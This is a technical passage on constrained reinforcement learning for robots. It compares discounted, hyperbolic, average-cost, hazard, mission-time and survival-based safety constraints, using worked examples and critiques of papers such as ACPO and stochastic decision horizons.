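A designer may be confident that the stop will come from outside but not know how often such stops occur. A designer who treats the average rate as certain will underestimate the chance of a long run.

For example, suppose the chance of stopping at each step is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and the designer considers both equally likely. The average is 1%, so the designer might choose γ = 0.99, which implies a 0.99% chance of reaching step 459. But the chance of getting that far is 63% if the true rate is 0.1%, and close to zero if it is 1.9%. These average to 32%, nearly all of it from the 0.1% case.

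Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, used this idea to explain why people and animals might discount the future less steeply as it gets further away. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the calculation for continuous time. Let r be the unknown but constant stopping rate, and describe the designer's belief about it by a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean is α/β. If the rate were known, the chance of still running at time t would be e^(−rt). Averaging over the belief gives

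∫ e^(−rt) · β^α r^(α−1) e^(−βr) / Γ(α) dr = (β/(β+t))^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For α = 1 this curve is a hyperbola, which gives *hyperbolic discounting* its name. With α = 1 and β = 100, the mean stopping rate is still 0.01 per step, but late harm keeps much more of its weight:

| Step | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight with an uncertain rate |
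|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0.179 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^-44 | 0.0099 |

Policy B, which always falls at step 459, now scores 0.179 instead of 0.0099 and fails a limit of 0.01. To pass, it would have to delay the fall until step 9,900, more than three minutes in. Policy A, which has a constant hazard of one in 10,000, goes from 0.0098 to about 0.041 and also fails. However, the two policies now have clearly different scores, whereas they were nearly equal under ordinary discounting.

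The same curve can describe a fleet in which each robot has its own constant stopping rate. Robots with high rates soon drop out, so those still running at step 459 mostly have low rates. Likewise, if a single robot is still running after t steps, a designer can infer that its stopping rate is probably low. Schultheis and colleagues show that the expected rate after t steps is α/(β+t). In the example, this rate falls from 1% at the start to 0.18% at step 459. The robot's chance of running for another 100 steps is 50% at the start and 85% if it reaches step 459.

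The stop is therefore no longer memoryless, and the best action can depend on how long the robot has been running. Schultheis and colleagues include time as an input when computing the best policy and solve the resulting equation with a neural network. They tested this on two simulated problems without a safety constraint.

Fedus and colleagues (2019) use a simpler method in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. According to Schultheis and colleagues, it solves the ordinary discounted problem for many values of γ and combines the results. The method is only approximate because its value estimates and policy don't change with time. This matters less when checking a given policy against a safety limit at the start of a run. The hyperbolic weight is an average of ordinary discount weights, so the policy's hyperbolic cost is exactly the same average of its discounted costs.

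With α = 1, the average lifetime is infinite because the belief puts too much probability on stopping rates near zero. The discounted failure probability still stays below 1, since it counts at most one failure. But if a robot is unsafe once in every 1,000 steps for as long as it runs, the expected number of unsafe steps is infinite. Schultheis and colleagues prove that hyperbolically discounted totals can be infinite when α is 1 or less. (Their theorem assumes only that the reward is bounded below, but the bound must be positive, since a reward of zero at every step adds up to zero.)

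But the total grows so slowly that, at 50 steps a second, it reaches only about 1.7 after a year. A designer can therefore keep α = 1 and end the count at a maximum service life, or choose α above 1. With α = 2 and β = 200, the mean stopping rate is again 0.01, the average lifetime is 200 steps, and policy B's score is 0.092, still nine times the limit.

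## Does a limit on long-run average cost solve the problem?

A designer who doesn't know how long a robot will run could limit its harm per step instead of its total harm. This takes neither a discount factor nor a mission time. If c_t is the cost at step t, the long-run average cost is

g = lim (1/n) E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(n−1)] as n → ∞,

and an *average-cost constraint* sets a limit on g. (If the running average never settles, Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses the highest level it keeps returning to.)

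A long-run average gives every step the same weight, so later harm counts as much as earlier harm. For example, the robot that skips every service and falls every 500 steps has a discounted total of 0.0066 falls at γ = 0.99, but its average cost is 0.002 falls per step, so a limit of 0.001 rules it out.

### From a discounted total to a cost per step

The discounted total and the average are closely related. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ gives the expected cost at the assumed stop. As γ approaches 1, the stop moves later, and the first m steps together have a weight of only 1−γ^m, which tends to zero for any fixed m. In an ergodic model the robot gradually forgets where it started, so its expected cost at step t approaches g. Nearly all the weight therefore ends up on steps whose expected cost is close to g, and for any fixed policy

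(1−γ) E[Σ γ^t c_t] → g as γ → 1.

The robot from the earlier example falls with probability 0.001 per step when upright and gets up with probability 0.2 per step when down, so in the long run it spends 0.001/0.201, or 0.498%, of its time on the ground. Its discounted cost multiplied by 1−γ is 0.474% at γ = 0.99 and 0.495% at γ = 0.999.

*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) gives a series for the difference. The discounted cost times 1−γ equals g + (1−γ)h plus smaller terms. Here h is the *bias*, the total extra cost of starting in a particular state. The robot starts upright, which is slightly better than its typical condition, so h is about −0.025.

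Convergence is slower when failures are rare or take a long time to develop. Suppose someone repairs policies A and B immediately after each fall, and each fall costs 1. Policy A has a constant hazard of one in 10,000, and policy B falls every 459 steps. Their discounted costs times 1−γ are:

| γ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
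| Limit as γ → 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 |

At γ = 0.99 the two policies look the same, although B falls 22 times as often. A γ that is close enough to 1 for one policy may be much too low for another.

### Do the best policies converge too?

Even if the cost of every policy converges, the best *permitted* policy may not converge. Suppose a robot can reach its workplace only by breaking down a door, which incurs a cost of 1 at step 0. Once inside, it earns a reward of 1 per step forever. It can also stay outside, where it earns no reward and incurs no cost.

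If the cost limit is zero, a discounted constraint keeps the robot outside for every γ below 1, because breaking the door has a normalised cost of 1−γ. The best possible reward per step is then zero. Under an average-cost constraint, breaking the door has zero cost, so the robot can enter and the best reward per step jumps to 1. With a limit of 0.001 there is no jump, because the discounted constraint already allows the robot in once γ reaches 0.999.

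The second limit works because staying outside keeps the cost strictly below it. Saldi assumes that a policy with cost strictly below the limit exists, for both discounted and average costs. For average costs, Saldi also needs conditions on how the process returns to a common set of states and how the influence of its past fades.

*Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives conditions under which the optimal discounted value and policy converge to the average-cost ones, for models with finitely many states and actions. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993) study *singular* constrained problems, where a small change in the model makes the optimal value and policy jump. *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains* (Tidball, Lombardi and colleagues, 2000) proves convergence of optimal values and policies for a more general class,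 in which a process can settle into one of several separate parts of the model. The proof uses general results on when the solutions of convex optimisation problems change continuously.

These theorems justify using a discounted problem to approximate an average-cost one as γ approaches 1. They don't show that 0.99 is close enough.

### When a robot can settle in different places

A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. If a policy can lead to more than one such class, its average cost can depend on where the robot starts and on chance.

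For example, suppose a robot has a 1% chance of wandering into a muddy yard, where it falls at 10% of steps forever. Otherwise it settles in a hall, where it falls at 0.01% of steps. Its expected average cost is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011.

A limit of 0.002 accepts this policy because the average across robots is 0.0011, but no individual robot has that average. One robot in a hundred falls 50 times as often as the limit allows, for as long as it runs. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general rule for calculating a policy's long-run average, which weights the average of each recurrent class by the probability of ending up in it.

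An optimal policy may even introduce such a lottery itself. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies sensors with limits on average frequencies. One optimal policy there chooses a class at random at the first step, steers the process into it and follows that class's policy from then on. The limits hold on average over the random choice, so an individual run can exceed them permanently.

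In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, Ross and Varadarajan (1991) avoid this by requiring the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. They prove that if any policy can meet this requirement, there is a stationary policy that meets it with a reward as close to the best as desired. Under this requirement, a robot in the example could no longer accept a 1% chance of the yard.

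Having several recurrent classes also makes learning harder. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025), which does not include a safety constraint, splits the task into steering towards the best class and performing well once inside it. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) measures visits to recurrent states separately from visits to states the process eventually leaves. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out that a single run may not visit all the relevant parts of the model, so an agent may need several runs. A robot that nobody resets has only one run, so if it settles in the hall, it learns nothing more about the yard.

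### ACPO and the case against discounted costs

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) claim in *ACPO* that discounted safety costs encourage algorithms to find policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". Agnihotri (2025) repeats the claim in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. The earlier examples support it, since a robot that always falls later on can still satisfy a discounted limit.

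Their answer is Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), which trains a neural network policy under an average-cost constraint. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates its average reward and average cost.
2. It estimates each action's advantage without a discount factor, by adding up the later differences from the long-run average.
3. It looks for a new policy with more reward whose predicted average cost is within the limit. The new policy must be close to the old one, because the predictions use states that the old policy visited.
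4. If no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, it takes a recovery step that gives a weight of 0.75 to lowering the cost and 0.25 to lowering the reward. In these tasks, less reward tends to mean fewer violations.
5. It shortens the step, if necessary, until the new policy approximately satisfies the constraint.

ACPO adapts Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier algorithm for discounted costs. Agnihotri and colleagues couldn't just set γ to 1 in CPO, because its performance guarantee subtracts a penalty for changing the policy, and this penalty is proportional to γ/(1−γ) even after normalisation. That factor is 99 at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. ACPO replaces it with a constant that depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process.

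That constant is too small. Agnihotri and colleagues assume an ergodic model and set the constant to one over the square root of the slowest rate, under any policy, at which the influence of the starting state fades. Suppose a robot switches between two halls with probability 0.005 at each step, whichever hall it is in, and no policy makes it switch more slowly. The influence of its starting hall fades by 1% per step, so the constant is 1/√0.01 = 10.

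Suppose the policy changes so that the robot has a 0.1% chance per step in the first hall of choosing an action that takes it straight to the second. Averaged over the two halls, this is a policy change of 0.05%. The paper's Lemma 3.3 limits the resulting shift in each hall's share of time to 0.5 percentage points, but the second hall's share rises by 4.5 points, from 50% to 54.5%. Without the square root, the lemma's constant would be 100 and the bound would hold in this example. The bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit relies on this lemma, so the proof of that bound needs a larger constant. The experiments don't depend on the lemma.

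### What the ACPO experiments tested

Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with five other algorithms on simulated tasks. In Gather, a robot earns reward for collecting green balls and incurs a cost for red ones. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a small road network and mustn't keep a light red for more than five seconds in a row. The researchers trained CPO, its close relative PCPO, and PPO with γ = 0.999. They did five training runs per task and, at regular intervals, tested each policy on ten trajectories of 1,000 steps.

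In Point-Gather, where the robot is a moving point, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% above CPO's and 36.1% above PCPO's, and it didn't violate the constraints more. With a four-legged robot, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%. ACPO violated its limits more in Grid and in Bottleneck, a traffic-merging task, but still did better than the other algorithms.

These results show that ACPO worked well on the benchmark, but they don't test the criticism about long-term safety. At γ = 0.999, the assumed lifetime is 1,000 steps, the same length as an evaluation trajectory. Even a violation at the last step would have kept 37% of its weight in the discounted cost. A policy that was safe for 1,000 steps and dangerous afterwards would have looked perfectly safe in this evaluation. The main gains are also in reward, so they are weak evidence about safety.

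The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting either. One of the other algorithms, ATRPO, was also designed for average rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues gave it a fixed weight on cost, and it violated the limit in several tasks while earning little reward. Dropping the discount wasn't enough to keep ATRPO within the limit, so ACPO's way of handling the constraint may account for much of its advantage.

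### Later work on learning under an average limit

More recent theory concerns how much harm an agent does while it is still learning. This matters for a robot that learns on the job, because the long-run average cost of its final policy doesn't include the falls it took while learning. Researchers usually add up the excess over the permitted cost across all n steps of learning. If this total grows more slowly than n, the average excess per step tends to zero.

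Many results cover *weakly communicating* models. These models have one set of states within which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever its policy. This assumption is weaker than ergodicity and allows some policies to have several recurrent classes.

According to Yu and colleagues, earlier computationally efficient algorithms for these models had bounds of order n^(2/3) or worse. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) presents one of these algorithms and also proves *strong duality*, which means that, with the right weight on cost, maximising reward minus weighted cost gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

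In September 2026, Yu and colleagues lowered the order to √n, apart from logarithmic factors, for models with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm includes the running total of excess cost in the state and applies a penalty when that total is above zero. The penalty gets steeper at first and then grows in proportion to the total, so no single step can produce an enormous penalty. Both the excess cost and the shortfall in reward are of order √n with high probability. No algorithm can do substantially better on both at once as n grows.

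For the humanoid's 1.6 billion steps in a year, n^(2/3) is about 1.4 million, while √n is about 40,000. The actual bound also multiplies √n by the number of actions and the square of the number of states, among other factors. With 100 states and 10 actions, the product of these two factors is 100,000. If the other factors are around 1, the bound is larger than the number of steps for the first six years, so it gives no useful guarantee until then.

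The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

- the agent knows the reward and cost of each action, but not the transition probabilities;
- some policy meets the limit with a known margin;
- an optimal stationary policy exists whose average reward and cost don't depend on the starting state.

In addition, the algorithm needs to know how much the reward and cost biases of that optimal policy vary between states.

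Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small model for 32,000 steps, repeating each simulation ten times. Its excess cost grew more slowly than the number of steps, whereas for two of the earlier algorithms, excess cost grew in proportion to the number of steps. The test was long compared with the ACPO evaluations, but 32,000 steps on the humanoid would last less than 11 minutes.

The bound lets safe periods offset dangerous ones, because the excess is a signed total. If the limit is one fall per 1,000 steps, a robot that goes a million steps without falling could then fall 1,000 times in a row and still have a total excess of about zero.

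### A failure that happens only once

So far, the robot could always get up after a fall. Now suppose its first fall destroys it. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the fall and nothing afterwards, the average cost over n steps is at most 1/n, which tends to zero. Every policy therefore has a long-run average cost of zero, even one that destroys the robot at the first step.

The designer could instead set the cost to 1 at every step from the fall onwards. A run's long-run average cost is then 1 if the robot ever falls and 0 if it never does, so the expected average is P(τ < ∞), the probability that the robot ever falls. Under persistent unbounded noise, this probability is 1 for every policy, so every policy violates a limit below 1 and satisfies a limit of 1.

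The average becomes informative if the robot is repaired immediately after each fall. If each repair makes the robot as good as new, k falls take about k times the mean time to failure, E[τ], so the number of falls per step tends to 1/E[τ].

| What happens after a fall | Policy A | Policy B | Always falls at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, one charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No repair, a charge at every later step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
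| Immediate repair, one charge per fall | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 1 |

Better learning algorithms can't fix the problems in the first two rows. If every policy eventually destroys the robot, the model is weakly communicating, because the robot leaves all its working states for good whatever it does. The theorem of Yu and colleagues can then apply, but all policies have the same average cost, so there is nothing to learn about safety. If one policy could keep the robot working forever and another could destroy it, the model isn't weakly communicating and the theorem doesn't apply.

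Repairs also have to be quick. Suppose each takes an hour, or 180,000 steps, and the designer counts falls per step of clock time. Policy A then has 5.3 falls per million steps and policy B has 5.5, because both robots spend nearly all their time in the workshop. Slower repairs would even lower the average. The designer can avoid this by counting only the steps when the robot is working.

Even with immediate repair, the long-run average cost depends only on the mean time to failure. Suppose half of all repaired robots fall at their first step and the other half fall at step 19,999. The mean is 10,000 steps, so the average cost is 0.0001, the same as for policy A, even though a newly repaired robot has a 50% chance of falling immediately.

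An average-cost constraint therefore suits recurring harm that people can repair and that matters mainly for how often it happens, such as a warehouse robot dropping boxes. It does not help prevent a failure that ends the deployment.

A limit on long-run average cost also ignores any finite period of harm at the start. The humanoid could fall at every time step for its first million steps, or about five and a half hours, and still have a long-run average cost of zero if it never fell again. A limit on discounted cost would rule out that robot because discounting gives the most weight to early falls.

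## What can be required when failure is certain in the end?

The strictest requirement a designer can set is a cost limit of zero, which, as explained earlier, rules out any failure whatever the value of γ. Wagner and colleagues therefore replace the requirement "never enter an unsafe state" with "expected discounted cost equals zero", which existing algorithms can handle.

Under persistent unbounded noise, no policy meets a limit of zero. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) likewise notes that guaranteeing safety with certainty generally requires a further assumption, such as bounded disturbances.

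When every policy eventually fails, an algorithm that aims for zero cost can only reduce it. SB-TRPO, an algorithm by Wagner and colleagues, changes the policy in small updates. Each update must achieve a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction possible within the permitted policy change, and can use the rest of that change to gain reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for models with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable discounted cost. If that cost is above zero, γ matters again, because it affects which policy has the lowest cost. For example, policy A (a constant hazard of one in 10,000) has a slightly lower discounted cost than policy B (a certain fall at step 459) at γ = 0.99, but a far higher one at γ = 0.95.

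In Wagner and colleagues' tests on seven simulated tasks, the share of episodes without any violation ranged from 66% to 100%. On the hardest task, the best of ten competing algorithms reached 89%, but its average reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the gap to 100% to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, so these results don't show that zero violations was impossible. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

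Even when failure is certain in the end, a designer can limit how soon or how often it happens without using a discount factor. The designer can limit the hazard, set a mission-time limit that restarts at every step, or require a minimum mean time to failure.

### A limit on the hazard

A hazard limit requires that, from every safe state the robot can reach, the probability of failing at the next step is at most p. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives

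P(τ > T) ≥ (1−p)^T.

A minimum risk of failure at each step makes failure certain in the end, but a maximum risk still guarantees a chance of surviving for a given time. If the risk at each step never exceeds 0.00001, the chance of lasting 1,000 steps is at least 99%, and the mean time to failure is at least 100,000 steps.

Control engineers often use a similar-sounding limit, the *stage-wise chance constraint*, which caps the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. It is popular for tasks with no end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe throughout an infinite run is zero (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*).

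A stage-wise limit is much weaker than a hazard limit if the engineer calculates every probability from the start of the run. Suppose a robot picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, falls at that step and gets up at the next one. Its probability of being on the ground is 1% at each of the first 100 steps, so it satisfies a stage-wise limit of 1%, yet it falls in every run. A hazard limit of 1% rules this robot out, because a robot that has not fallen in the first 99 steps is certain to fall at the next one. With a hazard of at most 1% at each step, a robot would have at least a 36% chance of getting through all 100 steps without falling.

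If the designer has a model of the robot's motion and the noise, a program can use it to calculate the hazard of each action one step ahead. Otherwise the designer has to rely on trials. If a robot gets through n independent trials from the same state without failing, the designer can be 95% confident that the hazard there is below about 3/n, because (1−3/n)^n is about 5%. Confirming that the hazard is below a limit of 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free trials per state, unless the designer can argue that similar states have similar hazards. Learning is also slow because a robot that meets the limit fails at most once in 100,000 steps on average.

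As with a discounted limit, the designer may have to apply the requirement only to recoverable states and count leaving them as the failure.

### A mission-time limit that starts afresh

A *renewed* mission-time limit requires that, from every safe state the robot can reach, the probability of failing within the next T steps is at most δ. To see what this implies, divide the robot's life into blocks of T steps. It gets through each block with probability at least 1−δ, given that it got through the earlier ones, so P(τ > kT) ≥ (1−δ)^k. The mean time to failure is the sum of P(τ > t) over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The kth block contributes T terms to this sum, each at least (1−δ)^k, and therefore

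E[τ] ≥ T[(1−δ) + (1−δ)² + …] = T(1−δ)/δ.

For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 99,000 steps, or 33 minutes for the humanoid. The bound is almost exact. For example, a robot that crosses a loose floorboard on its first step and every 1,000 steps after that, with a 1% risk of failure each time, lasts 99,001 steps on average. A hazard limit of 0.00001 guarantees the same 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, but it would forbid the crossing.

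If the designer checks the mission-time limit only at the start, the lowest possible mean time to failure drops from 99,000 steps to 991. A robot could then fall at its first step in 1% of runs and at step 1,001 in all the others.

A limit checked only at the start also lets the robot ignore safety once a run has become unsafe. Schmid and colleagues show this by calculating the best policies for such limits. They add a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. After a run becomes unsafe, the best policy minimises only the running cost.

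In one simulation, a vehicle has to get close to the centre of a map with a 90% chance of never entering a forbidden area. Under the newer method, a vehicle that enters by accident carries on through the area. An older method, which penalises every unsafe step, makes the vehicle leave as fast as possible, but its average running cost is higher (7,580 against 7,260). Both policies avoid the area in 90% of runs.

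The fishing example from Schmid and colleagues shows that a fixed end date can also encourage late harm. The task is to catch as many fish as possible in 100 steps, with at least a 75% chance that the stock never drops below 13 units. Under the older method, the policy protects the stock for most of the period, then deliberately wipes it out near the end, when few steps remain in which it can be penalized. Their own policy fishes more aggressively early on and tries to catch whatever remains when the stock is already at high risk. Neither method discounts the penalties. Schmid and colleagues conclude that this kind of limit suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and in which safety no longer matters after a violation. A renewed limit always covers the next T steps, so the policy has no end date to exploit.

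However, renewing the limit can make learning unstable. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose probability of ever reaching a failure state must be at most 85% from every state. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a fast, risky action and a slow, careful one. If it always takes the careful action, it fails 59% of the time. If it takes the risky action once and the careful one afterwards, it fails 82% of the time, which is within the limit, so a simple learning algorithm switches to the risky action. But the new policy always takes the risky action and fails 89% of the time, which exceeds the limit. The algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues avoid this oscillation with an algorithm that applies constraints recursively. A renewed mission-time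 limit can cause the same oscillation, since the risk of an action again depends on what the policy does later.

Standard learning methods also need a formula for how the failure probability changes when the policy changes slightly. Chen and colleagues say their earlier work was, to their knowledge, the first to provide one explicitly. They have since derived a less noisy version.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets a 1% limit on failure per mission takes 299 missions without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just below 5%. That takes about 100 minutes of robot time if each mission lasts 20 seconds, but 299 robot-years if each lasts a year. The result applies only to the starting conditions used in the tests, whereas a renewed limit has to hold from every state the robot may reach.

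### A floor on the mean time to failure

The designer can also require a mean time to failure of at least M steps:

E[τ] ≥ M.

A required mean time to failure is easy to explain but guarantees little about any single run. As with a limit on average cost, some robots can fail immediately if others last long enough to raise the mean. Suppose 99% of robots fall at their first step, and the rest have a constant hazard of one in a million per step from then on. The mean is about 10,000 steps, the same as for policy A. Requiring a mean of 10,000 steps from every safe state wouldn't exclude this design, because each surviving robot lasts another million steps on average.

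A floor does limit early failures if no safe state has a much longer expected life than the others. Let M′ be the largest mean time to failure from any safe state. The robot works for at most T of the first T steps and then, if it is still going, for at most M′ more on average. So M ≤ T + P(τ > T) M′, which gives

P(τ > T) ≥ (M − T)/M′.

If M and M′ are both 10,000, at least 90% of robots last longer than 1,000 steps. For policy A, the true figure is 90.5%.

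If the model is known, a program can calculate the mean number of steps to failure from each safe state. This mean is 1 plus the average of the means for the possible next states, where a failed state has a mean of zero. Byl and Tedrake's figure for the rimless wheel is a mean of this kind. Learning the mean from experience is harder because the agent has to observe very long runs.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets around this by using a discount factor. It considers a policy that acts as a safety filter, and gives it a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1−γ) at failure. If failure comes at step τ, the discounted total is (1 − 2γ^τ)/(1−γ). The expected total V therefore determines the discounted failure probability:

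E[γ^τ] = (1 − (1−γ)V)/2.

Jensen's inequality then gives the same lower bound on the mean time to failure as a discounted limit does, and this bound can likewise be far below the true mean. At γ = 0.99, it is 460 steps for policy A and 459 for policy B, although A lasts 10,000 steps on average. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases A's bound to about 6,900 steps, while B's stays at 459.

Testing a floor on the mean time to failure directly requires long runs, because runs of L steps can't show that the mean is above L without some assumption about what happens afterwards, such as a constant hazard. With a renewed mission-time limit, 20-second tests can support a mean of 33 minutes if they cover the safe states the robot can reach.

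### Stochastic decision horizons

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) places a constraint on the chance of surviving to a random time instead of on total cost. Its method uses the assumed stopping time N and adds a second way for the count to end.

The designer gives every state and action a *continuation probability* α(s,a), which is 1 if there is no violation and lower for worse violations. In the experiments it is e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how quickly the probability falls as c grows. With λ = 0.9, a violation of size 1 has a continuation probability of 0.41.

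At each step, imagine a coin that comes up "continue" with probability α. After the first "stop", no more reward counts, although the real robot keeps moving. Let B_t be 1 if every coin up to and including step t has come up "continue", and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise E[B_N r_N], subject to P(B_N = 1) ≥ ρ.

The agent earns the reward at the assumed stop only if it survives until then, and its probability of surviving that long must be at least ρ.

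An ordinary learning algorithm can solve this after a change of variables. The assumed stop comes no earlier than step t with probability γ^t, and all the coins up to that step come up "continue" with probability α_0 × α_1 × … × α_t. The reward r_t therefore has the weight

γ^t α_0 α_1 … α_t.

Multiplying each reward by its own α and replacing γ with γα produces exactly these weights. A violation then reduces both the current reward and the weight of everything that follows. To include the constraint in the same sum, the algorithm adds η, the weight on survival, to the reward at every step, so the agent earns a bonus for as long as it survives. For a fixed η, the algorithm doesn't need a separate estimate of future costs. To reach a particular ρ, it has to estimate the survival probability and adjust η.

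The method keeps γ, so it also keeps an assumed lifetime, which violations can only shorten. Milosevic and colleagues use it to train simulated humanoids at 40 time steps a second. With γ = 0.99, the assumed lifetime is 100 time steps, or 2.5 seconds, while an episode can last 25 seconds.

If α is zero for every violation, surviving until N means having no violation by then. For a robot that starts upright, requiring ρ = 0.99 is the same as limiting the discounted failure probability to 0.01, so policies A and B both pass. Milosevic and colleagues generalise this example by showing that a run certain to fail at step m still has a survival probability of 1−γ^m. The loss of later reward barely discourages late failure either. With a constant reward, everything from step 500 onwards makes up only 0.66% of the discounted total, so a robot that skips a service and falls at step 500 loses little.

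Milosevic and colleagues also prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the cumulative cost grows without bound. Suppose an agent causes harm of size M at its first step in about 1% of runs, and no harm otherwise. With λ = 0.9, harm of size 10 already ends the count almost every time, so increasing M hardly changes the survival probability, and a tiny adjustment to the 1% keeps it at exactly 0.99. But the expected cost rises from about 0.1 for M = 10 to about 10,000 for M = 1,000,000. This doesn't matter if every violation is equally fatal, but it is a serious limitation if some accidents are much worse than others.

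Survival does determine cost in one special case. If the cumulative cost up to N is exponentially distributed with mean J, the survival probability is 1/(1+λJ), so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Milosevic and colleagues checked how closely costs in eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks fit this distribution, using agents trained without a constraint. Two simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, came closest. In CarButton, a navigation task, the costs of runs with any violations were nearly exponential, but too many runs had no violations for the costs overall to fit.

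They then trained two versions of their method on the same tasks for a million steps, with five runs per task. VT-MPO and AS-SAC add the survival rule to two standard algorithms, MPO and SAC. They differ in whether a penalty for changing the policy still applies after the imagined stop. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode:

| Task | Cost of MPO without a constraint | VT-MPO reward | VT-MPO cost | AS-SAC reward | AS-SAC cost |
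|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 254 | 829 | 1.3 | 2,779 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 979 | 2,021 | 1.6 | 2,608 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid | 1.2 | 2,683 | 0.3 | 5,549 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 410 | 1,293 | 0.2 | 681 | 3.5 |
| CarButton | 250 | 15.5 | 303 | 0.1 | 311 |
| PointGoal | 56.5 | 15.6 | 59.6 | 25.6 | 57.6 |
| RacecarCircle | 10.8 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| PointPush | 36.3 | 1.8 | 13.4 | −0.3 | 80.7 |

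VT-MPO met the limit in six tasks and AS-SAC in five. Two of VT-MPO's successes, Humanoid and RacecarCircle, are weak evidence of improved safety, because plain MPO also met the limit there. The clearest gains were in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where costs fell from hundreds to almost zero. In CarButton and PointGoal, both versions did slightly worse than plain MPO. After three million steps, AS-SAC met the limit in PointGoal with a cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1. In CarButton its cost fell to 4.0, but its reward was −1.6.

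The costs in the table are undiscounted, which complicates comparing them with the limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues convert that limit to a threshold of 0.25 per step, as if it applied to discounted cost. PointGoal's cost of about 60 per episode, or 0.06 per step, exceeds the benchmark's limit but would be well within a threshold of 0.25.

They say their method doesn't forbid any unsafe action and can't guarantee a limit on cumulative cost. If an application needs either, they recommend other methods.

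### How the two policies score

Policies A and B make the differences between these requirements concrete:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure probability, γ = 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | A, barely |
| Failure within 100 steps | 1.0% | 0% | B |
| Failure within 1,000 steps | 9.5% | 100% | A |
| Largest hazard | 0.0001 | 1 | A |
| Mean time to failure | 10,000 steps | 459 steps | A |

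The rankings differ because A's risk is spread evenly over time, while all of B's risk is at step 459. A mission that ends before that step avoids B's fall, and a longer one always includes it. The largest hazard depends only on the worst moment, however late it comes, whereas the mean time to failure depends on the robot's whole life.

The discounted score is an average over missions of different lengths. Since the assumed stop is independent of the robot,

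E[γ^τ] = Σ P(N = t) P(τ ≤ t).

At γ = 0.99, missions shorter than 459 steps have 99% of the weight. Policy B never fails in these but always fails in longer ones, which have the remaining 1%. Policy A has some risk at every length, and its average risk happens to be almost the same as B's. A designer who sees only the two discounted scores can't tell that one robot usually lasts for minutes and the other always falls after nine seconds.

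Policy A isn't better for every job, though. B falls because a joint overheats. If the robot can pause after every 400 steps to let the joint cool, B never falls, while A falls as often per step as before. The table's largest hazard and mean time to failure don't reflect this because they are for a robot that walks without a break.
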